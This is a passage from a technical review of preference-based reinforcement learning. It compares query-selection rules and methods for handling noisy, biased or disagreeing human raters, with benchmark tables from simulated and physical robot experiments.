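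The remedy takes very little code. In the experiments, PEBBLE picks its queries from the last 100 trajectories, while the new method, QPA, picks them at random from the last 10 on most tasks. QPA also takes half of the experience used to train its value estimates from those recent trajectories, and it produces 20 cropped pairs from each label instead of one. The table gives average scores over five runs with a scripted teacher. PEBBLE and SURF chose their queries by disagreement.

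| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Two-legged running (cheetah) | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |

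With 60 labels, QPA learned to walk better than PEBBLE did with 150. On the other two tasks, it matched PEBBLE with roughly 40% fewer labels. These savings come from all three changes together. Adding only the recent queries to PEBBLE also improved it considerably on the three two-legged tasks where Hu and colleagues tried this. But across their ablations, the full benefit required combining recent queries with the change in training.

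The gains are much less certain on robot-arm tasks. QPA opened a drawer in 65% of attempts and PEBBLE in 58%, but with only five runs and standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, we can't tell which is better. With 100 human labels on the cheetah task, QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE.

Misalignment can't explain why choosing queries by disagreement sometimes hurt Christiano and colleagues' agents in 2017, though. As Hu and colleagues point out, a policy gradient method keeps only recent behaviour, so its queries are already drawn from that behaviour. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the three small networks gave a poor estimate of uncertainty.

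### When the uncertainty estimate is poor

Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty, including their own subspace method. They tested them on 12 simulated tasks, from running to twirling a pen in a robot hand, and repeated each task 12 times. The learner started with 8 labels, then asked 60 questions drawn from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A scripted teacher answered roughly 5 to 15% of the questions incorrectly.

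The researchers measured how well the reward model predicted 3,000 other labels, averaged over the whole course of learning, so a method scored well if it learned early. Choosing queries by information gain changed this score as follows:

| Uncertainty estimate | Change compared with random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
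| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace method | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Dropout, which is known to approximate uncertainty poorly, gained nothing from choosing queries. The subspace method had little to gain because it already learned well from random queries. When both methods used chosen queries, it beat the ensemble by 0.05. Choosing queries improved its result by only 0.01, so with random queries it must still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries. For these tasks, fitting the reward model better saved more labels than choosing queries did.

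The results also depended on the rule for choosing queries. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, choosing queries no longer helped either of the two strongest methods. The subspace method did far worse with disagreement than with random queries on two tasks, one with a person's recorded pen movements and one in a large maze. Information gain was the safest of the three rules, as the theory in the last section suggests, but its reliability depends on the quality of the samples of plausible reward functions used to compute it.

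They then repeated the test with labels from crowd workers, five times per task. None of the five methods did better with chosen queries than with random ones, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, while their methods fit a single reward function. If so, choosing queries might still help with one consistent rater, but this experiment gives no evidence of this.

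### Asking what would change the policy

Some of the rules in the last section look for the best behaviour instead of the whole reward function. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, designed a rule of this kind for a learner that has only a fixed set of recordings. After each answer, it does the following:

1. It trains several reward models on the labels so far.
2. It runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on each of them, which gives a value function $V_i$ for each reward model.
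3. It asks about the two trajectories for which a pair of value functions disagrees most about the lead:

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_i(\tau_2)\big) - \big(V_j(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

If one wipe is worth 5 points more than another under one value function and 2 points less under a second, the pair of wipes scores 7.

Each task had a budget of ten labels, apparently from a scripted teacher, with five runs. On ten Meta-World tasks, the new method's reported average was 65 (its ten printed scores average 67), compared with 30 for a learner that chose queries by disagreement. IDRL, an earlier method that chooses queries for what they reveal about the best policy, averaged 57. Much of the advantage over disagreement therefore doesn't depend on the new method's particular rule for choosing queries. On six maze tasks, the averages were 57 for the new method, 53 for IDRL and 27 for disagreement.

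Those learners differed in more than their queries, since the new method also plans less far ahead where its value estimates are uncertain. This makes it more cautious about errors in the reward. A separate test on seven Meta-World tasks kept this feature and changed only the queries. Averaged over the seven tasks, queries chosen at random scored 58, those chosen by disagreement 57, and those chosen by value differences 83. Disagreement did worse than random on four tasks. About two thirds of the gain from value differences came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, while the query rule made no difference on pressing a button.

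Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found an even sharper contrast between selection rules for language models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 models wrote an answer. A selection rule picked two of the answers, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers used the labels to fine-tune a model directly with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the fine-tuning benchmarks and 0.290 on the reward benchmark. They treat differences below 0.008 on the fine-tuning benchmarks and below 0.02 on the reward benchmark as noise.

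| Rule | Pair that it picks | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the least certain result | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its most dangerous rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS (new) | The best answer under one sampled reward and the worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
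| DeltaUCB (new) | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For fine-tuning, the three older rules did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are duelling bandit methods, which are designed to avoid bad options while learning. They picked good answers, but a comparison between two good answers gives the model little to learn from. The two new rules are designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 chosen pairs, to match training on a complete dataset without active selection.

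Here each prompt appears only once, and the model has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones in general. For that, a clear example with a reliable label may be more useful than a close call that the judge could get wrong. The earlier finding that lopsided comparisons carry little information was about ranking two good wipes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from active learning rather than from the gap itself. A fixed rule always pairs an answer from a small model with one from a large model of the same family, and assumes that the large model's is better. This rule uses no judge, yet it improved the fine-tuned model by 0.137, slightly more than either new rule did. But its reward model improved by only 0.100, far less than with random pairs, and its advantage disappeared with two other fine-tuning algorithms. Melikidze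 and colleagues attribute both failures to a lack of variety, since the two answers always come from the same two models.

### Does a better reward model give a better policy?

Most selection rules are designed to make the reward model more accurate, on the assumption that this will improve the policy. Zhou and Biyik tested this assumption by training policies on the reward models from all five of their methods, with five runs per task. The reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted labels, but the policies all performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward.

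One reason may be that the policies learned from fixed recordings. If the recordings show an expert, an offline algorithm can do well by copying them and largely ignoring the reward. In *OPRIDE*, Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the same offline algorithm a reward of zero everywhere. On the object-pushing task, it scored 57.5, while their own method scored 59.1 with ten labels. The learner that chose queries by disagreement scored 10.6, so its learned reward was much worse than none. On the sweeping task, the zero reward scored 29, the same as ten random labels, while ten labels chosen by value differences raised the score to 78.5. Whether selection appears to help can therefore depend on whether the task needs a reward.

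The language-model results also show that the best data for training a reward model can be poor data for fine-tuning a policy. InfoMax gave a slightly better reward model than random selection but a much worse fine-tuned model. This doesn't mean that accurate reward models produce bad policies, because DPO doesn't use the separate reward model.

A reward model can be useful without being accurate everywhere. In Hu and colleagues' navigation task, the reward learned from recent clips penalized detours more strictly than the true reward did, which made it a better guide for the agent.

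### The labels spent on tuning

The label budgets in these comparisons exclude any labels used to choose the algorithms' settings. Lee and colleagues optimised all the settings of every algorithm separately for each environment, which takes only computing time when the teacher is scripted. Someone with a new task and a human rater would have no true reward to tune against, and would need either extra labels or settings that carry over from other tasks.

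Zhou and Biyik's method is sensitive to three noise settings, which they chose by a sweep. With the wrong settings, the reward model improved for a few queries and then got steadily worse, or barely learned at all. They report these effects using 3,000 test labels per task, 44 times the training budget of 68 labels. For QPA, Hu and colleagues used a buffer of the last 10 trajectories for most tasks but 30 or 60 for the robot arm. They found that QPA was fairly robust to buffer size, although on four-legged running a buffer of 50 trajectories removed the improvement, and very small buffers risk offering clips that are too similar.

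Melikidze and colleagues tuned both the selection rules and the training methods. To make this practical, they had the judge score 30 answers to each of 60,000 prompts in advance. That is 1.8 million scored answers, compared with the 5,000 to 10,000 pairs in the headline result. Someone using the published settings wouldn't have to repeat this work, but would still have to generate many answers per prompt to choose from.

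Tuning a selection rule can easily use up the labels it saves, whereas random selection has no settings of its own to tune. Suppose a rule cuts the labels needed for a task from 2,000 to 1,000. If the designer tries two settings and collects new labels for each run, the total is back to 2,000.

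## What happens when the answers are noisy or people disagree?

People judging a table-wiping robot can give answers that conflict with its intended goal for at least four reasons. A rater may press the wrong key, which can happen on any pair of wipes. She may find two wipes so alike that she has to guess. She may sit where she can't see the back of the table, and so consistently prefer fast wipes that leave a puddle there. Or two raters may disagree because one hates streaks and the other wants the job done quickly, though each answers correctly by her own standard.

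Guesses on close calls contain information about the reward, because their frequency shows how small the gap is, as in the stain example, but random slips contain none. The rater who can't see the puddle answers consistently, so the learner can fit her labels well. But it then learns how wipes look from her chair, and more labels only increase its confidence. When two people disagree, each label contains information about the person who gave it, which the learner loses if it pools the labels without recording who answered.

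Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a single rater's errors by a flip probability $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$, the chance that she reports the opposite of the right answer for that pair. If an error-free rater would prefer $\tau_1$ with probability $P$, the learner sees

$$P_{\text{seen}} = P\,(1-N) + (1-P)\,N$$

If the noise comes from random slips, $N$ is the same for every pair. If it comes from close calls, $N$ is high when the two clips are similar. If it comes from a blind spot, $N$ depends on what the clips show.

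### The price of random slips

If $N$ is a constant $e$, the formula becomes

$$P_{\text{seen}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,(P - \tfrac12)$$

so slips shrink every lead by the factor $1-2e$. A wipe that would win 60% of comparisons wins 58% if the rater slips 10% of the time, 54% at 30%, and 52% at 40%. The number of answers needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of the lead, so close comparisons need about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50% no number is enough. A task that takes a careful rater 1,000 labels, or 80 minutes at 750 labels an hour, would take more than eight hours at a slip rate of 30%.

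Slips do more harm when the learner has to measure a large gap. When one clip's total reward exceeds the other's by 3, the evidence about the size of the gap comes from the 5% of answers that favour the worse clip. At a slip rate of 10%, slips outnumber these answers, and the learner needs about 4 times as many labels.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEBBLE learned to press a button in 93% of attempts when trained on 10,000 labels, 10% of them flipped. With 30% flipped, it succeeded in only 22% of attempts, even with 20,000 labels. According to the formula, it would have needed 40,000 to make up for the extra flipped labels.

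Errors on close calls do less harm because the two clips have nearly equal value. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which the Bradley–Terry model generated 300,000 labels, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free answer. The scaling trend found with perfect labels still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theorem predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

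### Six scripted teachers

Lee and colleagues built six scripted teachers into B-Pref to test learners against imperfect raters without hiring people. The Oracle is a perfect teacher, and each of the other five changes one thing about it. The Myopic teacher, for example, multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step back from the end of the clip, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight. The Skip and Equal teachers use a threshold of a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length, so the threshold rises as the agent improves.

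The table lists PEBBLE's results with these teachers, as measured by Cheng and colleagues. A score of about 1,000 is the maximum for walking.

| Teacher | How it answers | Two-legged walking (score) | Pressing a button (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher total reward | 877 | 100% |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their totals are close | 931 | 100% |
| Skip | Declines if neither clip earned much | 904 | 100% |
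| Myopic | Gives the end of the clip more weight | 763 | 99.8% |
| Mistake | Flips 10% of the Oracle's answers | 749 | 93% |
| Mistake, with twice the labels | Flips 30% | 431 | 22% |
| Stoc | Answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry model | Not tested | Not tested |

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their rebuilt version of the 2017 method, with all six. PEBBLE did better in most environments, by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both learned fairly well from Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Stoc's answers follow exactly the model that both learners assume, so even a correct model of the noise doesn't remove the need for more labels.

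On the four-legged walker, Equal and Skip were more useful than the Oracle. Cheng and colleagues found the same with PEBBLE, which scored 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip, against 620 with the Oracle. However, the scores varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to confirm the difference.

### Filtering suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues' own algorithm, RIME, tries to find the wrong labels. It relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that a partly trained reward model finds very surprising is probably wrong. Suppose no trusted label has a loss above $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so it gives a flipped answer at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and the loss on a flipped label is at least about

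$$-\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, the model gives every correct answer at least 82%, and labels to which it gives less than 18% are suspect. At each update, RIME does the following:

1. It computes this limit from the largest loss among the labels it trusted last time.
2. It adds a tolerance that grows with the spread of the losses and shrinks over training, because new behaviour also surprises the model.
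3. It trains on the labels whose loss is below the limit.
4. It reverses any label to which the model gives a probability below 1 in 1,000, and trains on the reversed version.
5. It leaves out the labels in between.

A filter of this kind can reinforce its own mistakes, so the reward model needs a reasonable start. During exploration before the first query, RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, then keeps both that model and the value estimates when the labels begin. On the walking task with 30% flipped labels, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the warm start raised the score to 483, adding only filtering and reversing labels raised it to 457, and everything together raised it to 741. On the button task, filtering and reversing labels produced most of the improvement.

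RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and tied on the sixth when results were averaged over five error rates of up to 30%. RIME scored 416 on four-legged walking, compared with 209 for PEBBLE, and pressed the button in 86% of attempts, compared with 50%. SURF did much worse than PEBBLE under noise, averaging 211 on two-legged walking, compared with 692. SURF turns its own confident predictions into labels, so it can multiply a rater's mistakes.

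RIME still performs worse when more labels are wrong. With 10,000 labels, the trained agent pressed the button in 99.9% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, but in only 39% when 30% were wrong. Doubling the number of labels raised that 39% to 80%.

### Changing the loss instead

A learner can also keep every label and limit the damage that a wrong one does. Cheng and colleagues tried several such methods with PEBBLE at a slip rate of 30%:

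| Method | Two-legged walking (score) | Pressing a button (success) | Hammering a nail (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute error in place of cross-entropy | 453 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping the labels with the largest losses | 572 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% | 59% |

With the absolute error as the loss, a label that the model confidently contradicts has almost no effect on training. The method that drops labels discarded a gradually increasing share of them, up to 30%. This limit matched the true error rate, which a designer with human raters wouldn't know.

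Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. Lee and colleagues had also found that it barely helped. They described it as following Christiano and colleagues, but Christiano and colleagues' formula, $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, adjusts the prediction rather than the label. In the earlier example of an accidental answer, adjusting the prediction removes almost all of the label's effect on training, while smoothing the label reduces the gradient only from almost 1 to 0.95.

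If the slip rate $e$ is known, another correction makes the loss right on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it for DPO, but the algebra works for any loss $L$ on a reported answer:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{reported answer}) - e\,L(\text{opposite answer})}{1-2e}$$

Suppose a model gives clip A a 69% chance of being the better clip when the right answer is B, and the rater answers wrongly 20% of the time. The corrected loss is 1.44 if she reports B and 0.10 if she reports A. The average, weighted 80% and 20%, is 1.17, the same as the loss on an error-free label.

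The correction removes the bias but not the need for extra labels, because dividing by $1-2e$ also magnifies the chance variation. Even when the model is certain of the reported answer, the loss keeps pushing the two totals apart, with a gradient of $e/(1-2e)$, or 0.33 here. Contrary answers on similar clips limit this growth when there is plenty of data, but they may not when a large network is trained on a few hundred labels. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, well below the rates researchers have measured in some robot datasets.

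### Errors that a filter misses

All these remedies assume that errors are random. Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that depend on the content of the clips, at error rates from 10% to 40%. They compared eight patterns of such errors with random errors on three walking and running tasks, with five runs each. At an error rate of 10%, RIME's final score was lower than with random errors in 20 of the 24 combinations of pattern and task.

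The table gives RIME's scores on the cheetah running task.

| Which labels are wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs with a large difference in motor torque | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs that the reward model finds closest | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mixture of similar and close pairs | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

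The filter fails on close pairs because, when the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a flipped label has a loss of only 0.69, far too small for the filter to flag. RIME sometimes scored higher with errors tied to torque than with random ones (625 against 363 on two-legged walking at a 30% error rate), perhaps because the wrong labels formed a recognisable group.

The close-pair errors are harsher than a real rater's would be. A person who can't tell two clips apart still guesses right about half the time, but this teacher mislabeled all of the closest pairs. It identified those pairs using the learner's current reward model.

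Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three learners without a filter. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for behaviour on which its reward models disagree. RIME did not come first in 94% of the settings on the cheetah task, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking. SURF was often the worst and RUNE the most stable. So a designer who doesn't know what kind of mistakes the raters make can't assume that a filter will help.

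Vision-language models, which can answer queries about images, gave a milder example of errors that depend on what is being compared. The smallest of three Qwen2.5-VL models gave the wrong answer on 46% of image pairs from CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Random errors at that rate would multiply the number of labels needed by about 140, and an agent trained on labels with such errors failed completely, with a return of −2,237. The agent trained on the model's answers reached −201 (zero would be close to perfect), because most of the wrong answers were about nearly identical images. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, error rates ranged from 30% to 46%, and no agent learned the task.

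### Raters who should be trusted, ignored or inverted

A rater who mixes up the left and right arrow keys gets everything wrong, yet her labels are as informative as a perfect rater's once the learner knows about the mix-up. Filtering would throw them away. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and learn it together with the reward:

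$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Labels that agree with the current reward push the rater's trust up, and labels that consistently oppose it push the trust below zero, which reverses their effect on the reward. If her answers are unrelated to the reward, her trust drifts towards zero. The raters never have to judge the same pair, since they all share one reward model.

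Labels alone can't determine the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, so three honest raters and one reversed rater can't be distinguished from one honest and three reversed raters with the opposite goal. Hosseini and colleagues choose the sign by majority, starting with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every rater so that the first update works like a vote. In small simulations with three reliable raters and one reversed one, this found the right sign in all 200 runs, while starting from a large random reward found it in 36%. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the vote chose the wrong sign every time.

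With three reliable simulated raters and one who gave reversed answers, the method succeeded in about 85% of attempts at sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm. RIME succeeded in roughly half as many, and PEBBLE in almost none. On a two-legged walking task with 500 labels, the method scored 533 when two raters were reliable, two answered at random and one gave reversed answers. It scored 263 when a third random rater replaced the reversed one.

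All these raters were programs whose reliability never changed. A rater that reversed its answers only some of the time ended up with a small trust value instead of a negative one. The method gives each rater a single trust value, so it also can't represent someone who judges speed well but puddles badly.

### One reward or several?

Flipping a rater's labels makes sense if there is one right answer. But the rater who hates streaks and the rater in a hurry are both right, and a reward fitted to their pooled labels may suit neither. When labels are pooled, a majority can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, though each person's preferences are consistent.

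Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, replace the single reward model with a mixture of four. A small network looks at the whole clip and assigns each model a weight $g_k$, and the clip's score is the weighted sum

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat R_k(\sigma)$$

An extra term in the loss keeps one model from dominating, so different models can apply different criteria, such as smoothness or efficiency. With labels from crowds of annotators, this method had the highest average in each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task. Yuan and colleagues attribute some of RIME's weaker results to its scoring each step separately, so the comparison doesn't only reflect how the methods handle noise.

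The weights depend only on the clip, and the formula doesn't include the rater's identity, so the mixture makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair. It can learn that people care about balance in some clips and speed in others, but it can't be used to train a different robot for each of the two table owners.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, do learn different policies for different people, from good-or-bad labels on single trajectories. One policy per person would need too many labels from each. It would also be hard to approve: US regulators treat powered exoskeletons as medical devices that require software validation and clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer can't validate thousands of personal versions. Their algorithm, PREC, learns a chosen number of rewards $K$:

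1. It trains a network on everyone's recordings to predict how the state will change, which gives it useful features without any labels.
2. It starts with $K$ reward models that use these features.
3. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains her labels.
4. It refits each reward model to the labels of its own group, and includes everyone else's labels with a small weight so that a small group doesn't overfit.
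5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, then trains one policy for each reward.

Very few labels are enough to place a person in a group, though ten would never be enough to learn a separate reward model for her. If one group's reward model gives each of her ten answers an 80% chance and another's gives each 60%, her answers are about 18 times as likely under the first. On four simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels, training one policy per group did better on three measures of social welfare than training a single shared policy or one per person.

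With good-or-bad labels, a strict rater and a lenient one may want exactly the same wipe but label mediocre ones differently. The model has no separate standard for each person, so it may wrongly put the two in different groups.

### What more raters can guarantee

Can a large enough crowd cancel out its members' errors? Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, answer this for $M$ raters who all judge the same pair in each of $K$ episodes. They assume an ideal rater who prefers the trajectory with probability $p_k^*$ in episode $k$, and limit how far each real rater $m$ may deviate from her over the whole of training:

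$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|p_k^m - p_k^*\big| \le \omega$$

Their algorithm's regret is at most $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, ignoring constants, logarithms and other factors. No algorithm can guarantee less than about the larger of these two terms. Hiring more raters reduces the first term, which comes from chance, but not the second, because all the raters may deviate in the same direction.

With 10,000 episodes and four raters who are each off by one percentage point on average, $\omega$ is 100 and the bound is 150. A hundred raters would lower the bound only to 110. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem where pooling leads to regret of about $\omega\sqrt K$, or 10,000 here, which is as bad as learning nothing. Their algorithm weights the comparisons to limit how far biased labels can shift the estimate.

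This assumption is hard to meet. If a rater would normally get a comparison right 95% of the time but slips 10% of the time, she is off by nine percentage points in every episode. Over 10,000 episodes, $\omega$ reaches 900, and it keeps growing as long as training lasts, so the average regret never reaches zero. Known random slips are easy to correct for, as shown above, but this theory has to allow for the worst errors of the same size.

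### When most answers contradict the reward

Few studies have measured how often people disagree with a reference reward on robot tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked five students from unrelated fields to teach the simulated hopper a backflip, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for backflips. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels, while PEBBLE did much worse. If the contradictions had been random slips, the 100 labels would have been worth about four accurate ones on close comparisons. More likely, many of the contradictions were about clips of similar quality, or the students had a slightly different backflip in mind.

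Yang and colleagues report higher figures in the FB-PbRL paper, where 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the reference reward in two existing sets of human labels for a simulated hand that turns a pen. They call the labels exceptionally noisy and conclude that label quality limits their method on these tasks.

Noise alone is a poor explanation for a contradiction rate above 50%. A rater who guessed every time would contradict the reward in 50% of cases on average, and independent errors can't raise the expected rate above that. The observed rate could still be higher by chance in a small sample. With 100 labels, guessing would produce 60% or more contradictions about 3% of the time, but with 1,000 it almost never would. Counting "equal" answers as contradictions could also raise the rate.

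Otherwise the raters must have been judging by something else. Knox and colleagues' work suggests that it could be progress toward the target. If the reference function adds reward for every moment the pen is near its target position, a clip that starts there and shows nothing happening gets a high total. A rater who looks for progress would prefer a clip in which the hand turns the pen most of the way, and her answer would count as an error. She might also prefer natural finger movements, or mark down a clip that ends with the pen slipping.

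The trained policies support this reading only weakly. FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89 on the two pen tasks, and a competing method scored 76 and 75. On four-legged walking, performance dropped as the researchers raised the share of flipped labels towards 50%. If the pen labels were as uninformative as labels flipped nearly half the time, the good scores are hard to explain unless the policies hardly needed the labels. That is possible, because training on the pen tasks also rewarded FB-PbRL for imitating the recorded behaviour. Training on shuffled or reversed labels would test this explanation, since the scores should stay about the same if it is right.

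A contradiction rate therefore isn't the same as an error rate. RIME would treat many of these answers as mistakes, dropping or reversing them once they conflicted with its reward model's predictions. A learner that assigns trust values to raters might reverse the answers of a rater whose goal was better than the reference reward.

### Questions that people find hard

Choosing queries by uncertainty can increase the error rate. A reward model's predictions are often uncertain for two clips because the clips are similar, and people also find similar clips hard to compare. By the formula for random slips, a selection rule that raises the error rate from 10% to 30% makes each label worth a quarter as much. The chosen pairs would have to be four times as informative as random ones to make up for this.

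Suppose a rater answers wrongly on 40% of pairs of similar-looking clips and 5% of pairs of clearly different clips. Two reward functions are equally likely to be correct. For one similar-looking pair, they give the first clip a 90% and a 10% chance of winning. For one clearly different pair, they give it 70% and 30%. Selecting the query on which the reward functions disagree most would pick the similar-looking pair. But after allowing for the rater's errors, the answer about that pair gives about 0.02 bits of information about which reward function is correct, compared with 0.10 bits for the other pair.

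Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty rules produced better walkers despite more ties, but that doesn't remove this worry, because their teacher recognised and reported every tie. A person may miss that two clips are equally good, or see a difference that isn't there. In Li and colleagues' tests, the errors fell on exactly the pairs the learner was least sure about, and RIME's score on the cheetah task at a 30% error rate dropped from 473 to 182.

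Information gain can take a rater's errors into account, but only if the learner knows which pairs she finds hard. A designer could estimate this by repeating some queries and checking how often her answer changes. Repetition would reveal guesses and slips, but not an error she makes every time because she can't see a puddle.

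## How well does it work on complex tasks with real people?

Most of the evidence comes from easier conditions than a real kitchen. Of the 13 results in the earlier table of label budgets, nine used scripted teachers, and all 13 came from simulators or video games. Zhu, Meger and Dudek observe in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) that most preference research in robotics replaces people with a known reward function because of the cost. Luu, Kim and colleagues call scripted teachers common practice in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

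The Meta-World experiments by Nabail and colleagues are typical of 2026. They rely on a scripted teacher, and the learner gets the simulated arm's state as exact numbers instead of camera images. Rewards in such benchmarks are usually dense, meaning they give points for partial progress, such as moving the hand closer to a handle. A scripted teacher can therefore rank two failed attempts that differ by a few millimetres, while a person would see both as failures.

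### People compared with programs

Few studies since Christiano and colleagues' have directly compared human and scripted feedback. Luu and colleagues had to use human labels for one set of recordings of the simulated hopper, because scripted labels, even in large quantities, didn't work with any of the methods they compared. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small gap between scripted feedback and feedback from eight people, who rated single clips instead of comparing pairs.

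If anything, this kind of test favours the scripted teacher, because the final score is usually the same reward that the teacher used for its answers. An agent trained by people loses points wherever they wanted something else. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

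People also sometimes disagree with one another. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. All three agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80% in the other, so any two of them agreed about 86% of the time. A third of the pairs showed one success and one failure, which should be the easiest to judge.

### Physical robots with cameras

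Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of different kinds of preference on a physical robot, reported in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They gave a Franka arm with two cameras four tasks: laying a table, moving toast onto a plate, folding a pair of shorts, and putting a cube into a chosen one of three bowls. The policy started from π0.5, a pre-trained vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

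Raters watched two complete attempts side by side and picked the better one separately for each of several criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. For the toast task, they wrote their own criteria, using 41 different names. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learned to score an attempt on any named criterion. The policy trained on both good and bad attempts, with each attempt's scores written into the instruction. After training, the operator writes high scores into the instruction to get good behaviour.

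The table shows success rates over 20 attempts per task and method. "One preference" means raters only said which attempt was better overall. The next column shows results for the same method with many more labels, 800 to 1,625 per task, to match or approach the number of answers used in the last column.

| Task | Pairs | Imitation | Imitation plus the robot's own successes | One preference | One preference, more labels | Several criteria |
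|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying the table | 325 | 68% | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 15% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 10% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into a bowl | 250 | 33% | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | 31% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

Asking raters for one overall preference per pair of attempts, the standard form of feedback since 2017, worked hardly better here than imitating the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues use the toast example to explain why. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is unclear which attempt is better overall, but raters can easily say which is more hygienic.

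More human time didn't make the overall preference work either. Each answer on a separate criterion took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because people gave about five of them per viewing. The 295 toast pairs therefore took about as much time as 800 overall preferences, while the method that used only overall preferences got 1,492.

The cube task inflates the advantage, since a single overall score can't express which bowl the operator wants on a given day. Without that task, scoring several criteria still averages 73%, compared with 40% for the best alternative. A more serious limitation is that three of the paper's four authors collected the data and preferences themselves, so it is unclear how well the method would work with outside raters.

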